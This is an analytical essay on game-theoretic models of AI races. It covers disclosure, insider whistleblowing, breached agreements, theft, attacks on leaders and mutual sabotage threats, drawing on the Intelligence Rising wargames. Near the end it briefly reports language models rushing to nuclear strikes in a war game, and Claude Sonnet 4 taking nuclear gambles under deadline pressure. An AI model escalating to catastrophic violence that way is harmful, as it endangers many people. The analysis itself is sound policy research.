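In this example, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/1.5, up to a maximum of 1 (full safety). Weak teams therefore take the largest risks. But the more capable team always wins, so a very risky winner is possible only if both teams are weak, which soon becomes unlikely as μ rises.

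When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind, however capable both are. When μ is large, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous in the lower two rows. In the top row, weak teams are common enough that public knowledge is less dangerous.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the first case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers today can compare their models on public benchmarks, so they are closer to the third.

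*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer always wins. If its lead is d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is about 2.718 and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% when m is 6.

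When luck also affects who wins, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, the order changes at m = 6. If a tiny lead settles the race, two states that know they are equally capable have a strong reason to cut corners. Once luck matters more, a tiny lead is worth little, and both soon become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

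Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster, as it could when several teams finished together in *Intelligence Rising*. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer. When states know neither their own nor their rivals' capabilities and enmity is 0.9, making the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's lowers the chosen safety level by 45%, unless it was already at its maximum.

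Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, two of which involve a country announcing its strength. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The researchers suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had been able to prove its claims, since a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

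The Sputnik launch, also in October 1957, did provide proof, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gap between the two countries. They were close in satellite technology, so public information made them compete harder.

This is plausible, but they chose the cases to illustrate the model, and an American official in 1957 could not easily have known which gap was large. On both occasions, the race sped up after a feared rival made an announcement. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also gives a reason to doubt that players who learn they are behind will give up.

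News that one competitor is behind can slow the others. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A government that wanted to slow its rivals might therefore gain more by proving that it was behind than by boasting that it was ahead. It would have to open its labs to make the proof convincing, because a state that was secretly ahead would also want to appear weak.

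### Seeing what a rival is doing

Fudenberg and Koh study a different kind of information, about how fast a rival is developing now. In one version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time, L, before deploying it. The model becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and adds to the danger only after it is deployed.

Suppose two firms are pacing at the speed of safety research, g, and one secretly starts racing at the full speed of 1. If the other notices and starts racing after a lag of L, the first has a lead of L(1 − g). Both now go equally fast, so the first firm keeps that lead and the extra profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag makes breaking the pace more attractive because it produces a larger lead.

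With the earlier values of α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever deployed AI is above the safety threshold, pacing is worth 0.40. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, breaking the pace is worth only 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, but more than 0.40 if the lag L exceeds about 0.61. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the longest lag at which the firms can pace together falls to about 0.09. A less dangerous technology therefore requires faster disclosure, because fear of disaster restrains the firms less.

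The lag matters only when the hazard is between the earlier cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, and above 1, they can sustain it at every lag. A mutual race remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so disclosure alone does not guarantee restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The evaluator could report how capable an internal model is without revealing how the company built it.

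Faster news can also make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop permanently, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, a firm that stops will fall behind for a long time before its rival stops too, so both may race forever. But each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. With faster news, a firm loses less by racing until it is clear that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait like this, neither stops.

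In their numerical example, the technology is very dangerous and, at one point, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach its rival, the firms can still stop together at a prearranged moment. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, waiting for confirmation is too tempting, and they race until disaster. Below about 0.56, a firm gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow quickly. An inspection system that is only somewhat faster could therefore make matters worse.

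These results are consistent with the ones about capability because the players learn different things. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, players learn how strong a rival is and then make a single choice, so they can't reward or punish what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what a rival has done and can respond to it. Real disclosures often reveal both a lab's strength and its past actions. For example, a benchmark score might reassure a rival that a lab has kept to the agreed pace but also show that the lab is only slightly behind.

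In all these AI race models, the modeller decides how much the players know. To represent the disclosure and secrecy moves from the games, a modeller would have to let players choose what to reveal and let their rivals draw conclusions from silence.

### An insider in the base example

In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of leading AI companies, along with AI researchers, called for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

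Suppose each developer in the base example has an employee who exposes racing with probability p. A developer whose racing becomes public loses F, for example through fines and cancelled contracts, whether or not a disaster follows. Whatever the other developer does, racing is worth 22 more than holding back, so the threat of exposure deters racing when pF exceeds 22. If F is 60, p must exceed about 0.37.

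At p = 0.4, the expected loss from racing is 24. If B holds back, A gets 72 − 24 = 48 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 30 − 24 = 6 by racing and 8 by holding back. Both developers therefore hold back, and the risk of disaster falls from 40% to zero.

False accusations weaken this effect. If an employee would accuse a careful developer with probability q, the threat of accusation discourages racing only to the extent that p exceeds q. With p at 0.4, q at 0.1 and F at 60, racing adds only 18 to a developer's expected loss, and both developers race again.

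The outcome also depends on whether both developers have such an employee. If only A does, A holds back while B races, so a government that mainly wants A to win would have a reason not to protect whistleblowers unless its rival protected them too.

The value of p depends on whether employees choose to speak. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have some moral motive and that between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. If an employee has a 60% chance of facing retaliation and would lose R from it, they speak only if giving the warning is worth more than 0.6 × R to them. Legal protection can lower R, and a reward can make speaking more attractive.

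The 30 cases cannot show how large p is, because they include only people who spoke. If nine out of ten employees who knew about a similar problem kept quiet, none of the nine would appear. But the high rate of retaliation may make an employee's warning more believable. A company has a reason to accuse a rival even if the accusation is false, while an employee who accuses their employer may lose their career.

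The developer or its government can also try to lower p. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a state under inspection might retaliate against whistleblowers and block or alter their messages. One possible defence is for all employees to visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. This would be especially impractical at large companies such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

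### When exposure adds to the danger

The discussion so far has covered only how exposure punishes the racer. Exposure may also show a rival how to catch up, or frighten the rival into attacking.

In the base example, B races whatever it believes about A, so news about A's choice cannot make B more reckless. Suppose instead that B does not know the method needed to race, so it must hold back. If A races in secret, the risk of disaster is 20%. If an insider then exposes A, B learns the method and races too, which raises the risk to 40%. If B also attacks A, the risk rises to 70%. A still loses 60 after exposure, and each developer wins half the cases that do not end in disaster.

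The table shows the overall risk of disaster if A knows the probability of exposure and chooses its best action.

| Probability of exposure | A only loses 60 | B also catches up | B catches up and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a 20% probability of exposure and a rival who catches up, for example, A gets 72 in 80% of cases and 30 − 60 = −30 in the rest. Its expected payoff is 51.6, slightly more than the 50 from holding back, so A races. In that case, the insider has raised the risk from 20% to 24%. If the probability of exposure were 30%, A would expect only 41.4 and would hold back.

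Protecting whistleblowers can therefore make this race more dangerous at first and safe later. A more violent response by B makes exposure worse but also deters A at a lower probability of exposure. The threat deters A only if A knows about it. If A wrongly believes that nobody will talk, it races even when the true probability of exposure is 40%. The risk is then 28% if B catches up and 40% if B also attacks.

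*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, gives another reason to worry about helping a rival catch up. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leak could give it the step it needs to do so. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), judging by its title, concerns a similar danger.

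A false warning can start a race even if it reveals no useful research. In the more dangerous version of the base example, each developer prefers to race only if the other does. If an employee mistakenly reports that A is racing and B believes it, B races even though A was being careful, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

Insiders may avoid some of this by reporting to a regulator instead of the public. The California report notes that the European Union's AI Act provides a right to complain to a market surveillance authority. If the regulator can punish A without revealing A's method to B, A faces only the loss of 60. A then holds back only if the probability of exposure is above 37%, compared with 22% when exposure also helps B catch up. Confidential reporting makes a warning less dangerous, but it also deters A less, so the regulator would need a larger penalty or more employees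 willing to speak.

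## Sudden defection and attacks on the leader

A player who learns that a rival has broken an agreement can start racing too, or attack. Teams in *Intelligence Rising* did both, and sometimes attacked a leader who had broken no agreement.

### How agreements broke

In the few games with an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it was complying or trying to defect. The more effort the players had put into verification, the harder it was to defect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that there was usually at least one defector, although the question may have given some players the idea.

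The defectors were teams with a lot of AI research capacity. This makes sense because a team that could not win the race anyway had little to gain by cheating.

Races also often led to negotiations late in a game, and under time pressure these usually failed to satisfy both states. When teams signed a hurried agreement, someone often defected, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict. The facilitators think the best chance of a good outcome comes from trust built over years, followed by a treaty with strict verification.

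### Repeating the base example

In the original base example, an agreement to hold back does not work, because each player chooses only once and A gets 72 instead of 50 by breaking it. A has a reason to keep the agreement only if B can respond later.

Suppose A and B play the same game every round for a new prize of 100. If there is a disaster, they lose only that round's prize. The *discount factor*, δ, is how much a player values a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 50 in the next round is worth 45 now. A and B agree to hold back, and each will race forever once it discovers that the other has raced.

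If B takes k rounds to discover a breach, A gets 72 in each of those rounds and 30 in every later one. Keeping the agreement is worth 50/(1 − δ) to A, and breaking it is worth (72 − 42δ^k)/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps the agreement if δ^k is at least 22/42, or about 0.524. Breaking it gains A 22 per round before B responds and loses A 20 per round afterwards, so A must care enough about the later rounds to keep it.

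The last column of the table adds a chance after each round that the race ends permanently, for example because somebody has built an AI that settles the contest.

| Rounds before B discovers a breach | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Highest chance of the race ending, per round, if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5% |

With δ at 0.9 and discovery after two rounds, δ^k is 0.81, well above the 0.524 needed to sustain the agreement. Suppose a breakthrough then gives the race a 25% chance of ending after each round. Players now receive future payoffs only if the race continues, so the effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. That lowers δ^k to 0.456, and both players want to break the agreement, though neither has become more hostile or greedier. An observer who saw only the breach might conclude that the defector had been lying all along, and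 a coder working from a game record could easily make the same mistake.

The breach is sudden only if the breakthrough surprises the players. If they know from the start which round will be the last, both will race in that round, so neither can threaten to punish a breach in the second-to-last round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement never holds. Players in *Intelligence Rising* could see the end of the session coming, which may explain some of their late defections. Real governments have no scheduled end, although they might feel that they do if a rival seems close to superintelligence.

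Restraint would be easier to sustain if a disaster ended all later rounds too, because a player who raced would risk every future prize. With discovery after one round, the lowest δ that sustains restraint would fall from 0.52 to about 0.41.

Much of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would in effect shorten the time before a breach is discovered. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require coalition authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A forbidden training run in a monitored building should therefore be discovered quickly. Secret work on better algorithms may not need unusual amounts of computing power. To detect it, the treaty relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers, which could take much longer. A modeller could give the two kinds of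 breach different detection delays. If the race has a 10% chance of ending after each round, an agreement survives a one-round delay but not a four-round delay.

### When an election changes the payoffs

In *Intelligence Rising*, the facilitator rolled dice for a US presidential election every two turns, which represented four years. The economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference affected the result. As an election approached, the American team could use its few actions solely to keep its party in power. After a change of president, the team often dropped its earlier strategy.

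Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a shift from a Democratic to a Republican president usually greatly disrupted trust and agreements, and tended to end badly for the world. They found Chinese teams more consistent. Both findings are mainly evidence of how the players, mostly Western, imagined each government. The facilitators noticed that even US citizens struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's. Portrayals of Republican presidents also varied a lot. Modellers can learn from these games that an election might end an agreement, but the games are a poor guide to which party would end it.

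Game theorists can treat an election as a random change in one player's payoffs. Suppose that in each round there is a probability q that A gets a new government that values racing so highly that it will race from then on, whatever B does, and that B finds out one round later. With δ = 0.9 and q = 10%, holding back until it sees A race is worth about 383 to B over all rounds, and racing immediately is worth 338. With q = 30%, the values are 320 and 329. Racing immediately becomes the better choice when q is above about 24%, so B breaks the agreement while A's current government is still keeping it, because a future government might not.

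Part of the problem is that B might be holding back in the round when A changes course. If a new government had to announce its policy before either side chose, B would avoid that risk, and the agreement would hold until q reached about 42%. A rule requiring governments to give notice before leaving could therefore protect an agreement even if it did not stop anyone from leaving.

### Theft and attacks by the side that was behind

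Theft of AI models or research secrets was very common. It mattered most near the end of a game, when, surprisingly often, one bloc led in cyber power and the other in AI research. A successful theft on the final turn let the thief catch up immediately. This sometimes caused an attack or a new round of negotiations, but in other games nobody responded in time and both blocs went ahead with deployment.

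Second-place blocs attacked in quite a few games, and these attacks could also be attempts at theft. In a typical example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to the most advanced AI and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the work, hoping to steal the technology if it succeeds.

Armed force rarely mattered much before the end of a game. When it did, the conflict was usually over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In about a third of the more recent games, chips were China's main reason for acting against Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the chipmaker TSMC's factories. This set Western companies back but did not stop AI progress. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

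The facilitators think a losing state will feel justified in attacking if no treaty guarantees its autonomy, because the winner's AI could threaten its existence. They also describe rival states sometimes attacking when the leading companies neglected safety, because they considered the companies' AI too dangerous. A treaty on autonomy would not address that fear, so a researcher coding these games should record which motive the attackers gave.

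According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, reduced the number of researchers and gave everyone a reason to rush deployment.

### Adding an attack to the base example

To include this move in the one-shot game, the modeller adds a second stage in which a developer who sees the other racing alone can attack. Attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by 5. A successful attack wipes out the racer's lead and puts both players in the same position as a mutual race, with 30 each. Even a successful attack therefore raises the risk of disaster, from 20% with a lone racer to 40%.

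Here is what happens if A races while B holds back.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | B's payoff without attacking | B's payoff from attacking | A's payoff from racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 7.4 | 72 | A races and B does not attack |
| 40% | 8 | 11.8 | 55.2 | A races and B attacks |
| 60% | 8 | 16.2 | 46.8 | A holds back, because that is worth 50 |

B is willing to attack once the chance of success exceeds about 23%, but A is not deterred until that chance exceeds about 52.4%. A's threshold is the same as in the repeated game because A again weighs a gain of 22 against a possible loss of 42. Between the two thresholds, A races even though it expects an attack, so weapons of intermediate effectiveness lead to the most violent outcome.

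A mutual race remains possible even with a perfect weapon. If A expects B to race, holding back and attacking gives A at most 30 − 5 = 25, less than the 30 A gets by racing. The threat of attack can help two careful players stay careful, but it gives two players who are already racing no reason to stop.

Suppose B steals A's research instead of destroying it, so that each wins half of the cases in which A's racing causes no disaster. Both then get 40. B prefers this to the 30 it would get from an attack, but A has less to fear, so the threat of theft deters A only if theft succeeds more than about 69% of the time. This could be one reason theft was more common than attack in the games, along with the simpler reason that a team could steal in secret.

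### Threatening data centres on purpose

Some proposals would use such threats to prevent a race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a regime in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and suggests that it may arise by default. Its main example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state might sabotage a rival's project because the project could give the rival a decisive advantage or because the AI could escape control. It could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally, the threat alone would persuade governments to avoid provocative projects.

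The proposal also includes measures to keep the threat stable. To reduce misunderstandings, states would tell each other clearly how they would escalate and let rivals see some of what happens inside their data centres. They would also build the data centres far from cities to limit deaths in an attack.

The name recalls mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* identifies a difference. In its simple model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Here I is the cost of acting, π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D is the damage if it does not. With I at 1 and π at 0.5, raising D from 2 to 10 raises the threshold from 4 to 12, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

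In the paper's AGI race, D has no effect on when a player deploys. Waiting does not make a disaster less likely, because the rival can deploy instead, and there is no credible second strike to fear. MAIM tries to add a punishment through the threat of sabotage, but the sabotage would have to happen before deployment, since the winner's AI might be able to prevent it afterwards. Rivals would therefore have much less time to notice a breach and respond than a country with missile submarines has.

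Under MAIM, states rely mainly on weaknesses that already exist. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to create new ones. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The two countries make a deal in 2029, open all AI research to the public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

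Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains the "mutually assured compute destruction" that Plan A relies on. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would go to Canada. Either country could then cripple the other's AI without bombing the other's territory, if it was willing to lose its own computing power in return.

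In the base example, this amounts to an attack that almost always succeeds. Suppose each player gets 20 if both lose their chips. If A races alone, B gets 20 by carrying out the threat and 8 otherwise, so it carries out the threat. A can expect this, so it holds back.

A might also consider striking first. If A destroyed B's chips and kept its own, it would have no rival and could develop its AI carefully for the full prize of 100. If B retaliated, both would get 20. The strike is worth more than the 50 from mutual restraint if A has more than a 37.5% chance of escaping retaliation. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects generally that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. In this example, vulnerability produces stability only if each side can still destroy the other's chips after losing its own.

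Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient places instead of countries with their own interests. A host government might demand payment, forbid an attack on its soil, or take over the data centres in a crisis. A modeller would need to include the hosts as players to find out whether the threat would survive their choices.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power and threaten to destroy it, but includes no procedures for making decisions. If the two countries disagreed about whether the deal allowed a new model, they might have no accepted way to settle the matter before one of them carried out that threat.

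Forethought's own worry is that the potential for rapid progress would build up during the slowdown and, if the deal collapsed, could produce a much faster intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems. If this explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up would do little further harm. If the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the failed deal could make things far worse. In the repeated game, a faster explosion makes the race more likely to end before the other side can respond. The agreement then needs a punishment that works immediately, which is why the threat to destroy chips is so central to Plan A.

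### Misjudgement and escalation

Deterrence also depends on what each side believes about the other's weapons. Suppose B's attack has a 60% chance of success but A thinks the chance is 40%. A races and B attacks, although A would have held back if it had known the true figure.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect such mistakes. Governments can count planes and missiles but cannot count AI capabilities in the same way, and existing tests are imprecise. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

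The danger of war can make B's threat to attack less credible. Suppose an attack with a 60% chance of success can also start a war in which each side loses 100. Without that danger, B gains 8.2 by attacking a lone racer. If the chance of war is above about 8%, B does better not to attack, and if A knows this, it can safely ignore the threat.

If B counts A's victory as a loss of 100 instead of zero, B gains much more from stopping a lone racer and will attack unless the chance of war exceeds about 33%. This greater fear of A's victory makes B's threat more believable and war more likely.

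Fear also makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose B is unsure whether A is racing, and a successful attack on a careful A would start a mutual race. Leaving aside the danger of war, the original B attacks only if it is more than about 67% sure that A is racing, while the frightened B needs to be only 13% sure. The frightened B has equal chances of victory and defeat whether both sides hold back or both race, so it loses very little by attacking a careful A. Better inspections could help such a government more than better weapons would.

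Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether governments would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. A cyberattack might not be enough to stop it, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make the danger seem just as immediate. The payoffs in an attack model may therefore change sharply once a government is convinced that superintelligence is close.

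Milder forms of sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, warns that AI could improve surveillance and make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to use missiles. In the base example, a cyberattack is not worth attempting if its chance of success is below 23%, and B would then have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war.

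The leader could instead try to make an attack seem unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, a leader who may be restrained or aggressive sends a signal, and a rival then decides whether to attack before the leader becomes dominant. A public promise can reassure the rival if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination, so the penalty would have to be enormous.

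Spending money in advance does not help in this model, because an aggressive leader has the most to gain from being left alone and will pay too. Shutting down a data centre worked for A in the earlier example because a player planning to race had less to gain from being believed than one planning to hold back.

Even an honest promise may fail if the leader's government can change. Patell and Guest show that the rival holds off only if the probability of a change to an aggressive government is no more than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 20%. A 30% chance that the next American election brings in an aggressive government would then be enough to provoke an attack on the current one. Doubts about the technology make the rival more patient. If it thinks there is only an even chance that AI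 will give the United States the power to dominate it, the limit doubles to 40%.

Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would bind later governments too. One speculative idea is a switch that automatically cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The Iran nuclear agreement had a somewhat similar mechanism, under which a complaint about a serious breach would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival might fake the trigger signal, and a later American government could train new AI systems not connected to the switch.

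## Which moves deserve a place in the model

Adding every move from the games would make the model too complicated to understand. The table compares the main candidates. The thresholds come from different versions of the base example, so they show when each move matters but can't be used to rank the moves by importance.

| Move | What it changes | Threshold | Evidence from games |
|---|---|---|---|
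| Forming a bloc | Players | Two of three labs merge if each gives up less than 6.7 | Strong that blocs form, weaker on which ones |
| Paying for restraint | Actions, payoffs | Mutual payments above 22 stop the race | Governments often traded with companies, but racers hardly ever paid each other |
| Nationalizing labs | Players, payoffs | An attempt that costs 25 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 62.5% | Moderate, and heavily dependent on rulings |
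| Sending a costly signal | Actions, information, timing | In the more dangerous version, a cost between 30 and 35 is convincing | From RAND's space game, not an AI game |
| Exposing a racer from inside | Players, information, payoffs | With a penalty of 60, a 37% chance of exposure stops the race | None among the recurring moves |
| Secretly breaking an agreement | Information, timing | If discovery takes one round, restraint holds when δ is at least 0.52 | Usual where an agreement existed, but few games had one |
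| Attacking a lone racer | Actions, timing | The threat deters racing if an attack succeeds more than 52% of the time | Quite a few games |
| Stealing research | Actions, information, timing | The threat deters racing if theft succeeds more than 69% of the time | Very common |
| Changing government | Payoffs, timing | With δ at 0.9, an agreement fails if the chance of a hostile new government exceeds 24% per round | Common, but the rules scheduled the elections |

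A modeller who chose moves by frequency alone would include theft and miss whistleblowing, which can matter more. Players stole research constantly, but the threat of theft deters a racer only if theft is quite reliable. Whistleblowing was not among the recurring moves, yet in the base example a moderate chance of exposure by an insider would stop the race.

A threshold also shows when the modeller can leave a move out. In the base example, B attacks a lone racer only if the attack has a better than 23% chance of success. If experts' estimates run from 5% to 15%, B never attacks and the modeller can drop the move. If they run from 30% to 70%, B attacks at every estimate and the model's result depends on which expert is right, so the attack belongs in the model.

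### When two moves interact

Each threshold in the table assumes that the other moves are absent. This can be misleading because nationalization, for example, can make an agreement easier or harder to break in secret.

Suppose A and B have agreed to hold back in the repeated game, δ is 0.9, and the race has a 10% chance of ending after each round. If a breach by a private lab stays hidden for two rounds, the agreement holds. A's government then takes over the lab and classifies its work, so a breach would stay hidden for four rounds and breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile. If the takeover instead brings all the country's chips into one building with foreign inspectors, discovery might take one round, and breaking the agreement becomes less attractive than before the takeover.

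Nationalization also changes who decides whether to cheat. A government that counts a disaster as a loss of 150 gets 50 from mutual restraint and only 42 from racing alone, so it has no reason to cheat, no matter how well it could hide the breach. A government that only wants to win gets 72 from racing alone, just as the lab did. Nationalization can therefore remove the motive for a breach while making one easier to hide, and B may not know which kind of government it faces.

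The games contain hints of both effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that combining nationalization with international agreements solved the coordination problem best, but few games had both, and in those games deception could still undo the agreements. In one of their examples, China nationalizes Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power, which would also help it steal research. A modeller who added nationalization without changing the detection delay or the payoffs would wrongly conclude that nationalization had no effect on the agreement.

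### Moves that come from the rules

Some moves may appear in a record only because of how the game works. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), for example, fifteen language models played 54 matches of a war game on a small grid, each trying to destroy its opponent's base. A rush to nuclear weapons was the dominant strategy, and typically only one side launched. Ricci attributes this apparent failure of deterrence largely to the rules, under which both sides chose secretly and at the same time whether to launch. The pattern is still informative if real governments would face the same conditions, but not if they would have some warning.

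In *Intelligence Rising*, betrayal is the most suspect move, because the facilitator's private question about defecting may have planted the idea. But in almost every game, facilitators also asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever did so because of imminent safety concerns. Teams therefore didn't make a move just because it was offered. They often accepted the offer to defect, which could help them win, but not the offer to delay, which could cost them victory. The question may have made betrayal more common, but it probably did not create the motive.

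Facilitators' rulings also affect the record. Facilitators required extra checks for American takeovers, so the rarity of these takeovers partly reflects the facilitators' opinion of American law and politics, which may well be right. But a modeller who copied the frequency into a model would be treating it as evidence of what players wanted. It would be better to count the attempts in the games and ask constitutional lawyers how likely such attempts are to succeed.

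Scoring has a similar effect. A state could win partly by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power, so pursuing that power doesn't show that the state would want it for its own sake.

Most players already knew about AI risk, and in almost every game at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suspect that this sometimes reflected the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Players with technical backgrounds often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A game for engineers would therefore produce a different list of moves from a game for civil servants, even under the same rules.

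This bias weakens only some of the findings. People who worry about AI risk should, if anything, be more reluctant to race than others, so the choice of who to invite is unlikely to explain why they raced. Their proposals for a pause are weaker evidence, because players who had never thought about superintelligence might not make them.

A known last turn is also a problem because it rewards late betrayal. Deadlines mattered too in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where the model Claude Sonnet 4 did well in open-ended scenarios but was vulnerable to nuclear gambles when time was running out. A facilitator can hide the end by rolling dice after each turn to decide whether the game continues. If the repeated base example has a 20% chance of ending after each round, and the players care about later rounds as much as the present one, restraint can hold as long as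 players discover a breach within two rounds. However, hiding the end also removes the deadline pressure that governments might feel as a rival nears superintelligence.

### How small can the model be?

The original payoff table has four cells. If each player also had seven separate yes-or-no choices, each would have 256 possible plans and the table would have 65,536 cells. A third player would raise that to almost 17 million. Roussel and colleagues warn that extra complexity can make a model harder to understand and less broadly applicable.

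They defend their choice of two states on the grounds that the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence are highly concentrated. The early trials of *Intelligence Rising* support this choice, because teams with no role in advanced AI had few useful actions. A third country that can only issue statements does not need to be a separate player in the model.

But concentration in two countries can still leave decisions to more than two people or organizations. Roussel and colleagues list contests inside each country as a possible extension. For example, an American governing party that wants to keep power may choose short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interests. They also suggest adding more states, which they expect would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational.

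Despite the results of their early trials, Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a larger game with many more actors would probably be worthwhile, although the extra actors might make little difference. They also admit that their game gave startups too small a role. Startups appeared only as outside shocks, while real startups were building some of the most innovative systems. A startup with a strong model is quite different from a government with no AI research. In the base example, a third racing lab raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 60%.

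Roussel and colleagues also suggest adding a third action, in which a state keeps developing but puts more effort into safety. They expect it to be rational only under very specific conditions. The base example shows how a modeller could find those conditions.

Suppose each player can also choose careful development, which adds 0.05 to the risk of disaster, compared with 0.2 for racing. Against a player who holds back, a careful developer wins in 80% of the cases where no disaster occurs. If both develop carefully, the risk is 0.1 and each gets 45. If one develops carefully and the other races, the risk is 0.25, so they split 75 in proportion to their chances of winning.

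A careful developer facing a racer must win at least 40% of the time for its share of that 75 to match the 30 it would get by racing too. If it would win less often, both players race as before and the third action changes nothing. Both develop carefully if it would win more often than that, and the risk of disaster falls from 40% to 10%. Whether the action deserves a place in the model therefore depends on how much the extra safety work slows a developer down.

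The best reason to study games before settling on a small model is that modellers cannot find their own blind spots by thinking harder. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes an "Impossibility Theorem" that nobody can list the things that would not occur to them. A modeller can defend leaving out a move only if they have considered it. It therefore makes sense to collect a wide range of moves but add only a few to the model.

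For a general model of a race between two states, a sensible first extension would be to add several rounds, a delay before players discover a breach, and the option to attack. Secret breaches and attacks both appear in the games, and the length of the delay and an attack's chance of success are uncertain enough that each could be above or below its threshold. Nationalization and side payments matter more for a model of what a government should do about its own labs.

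### Changing the rules of the game

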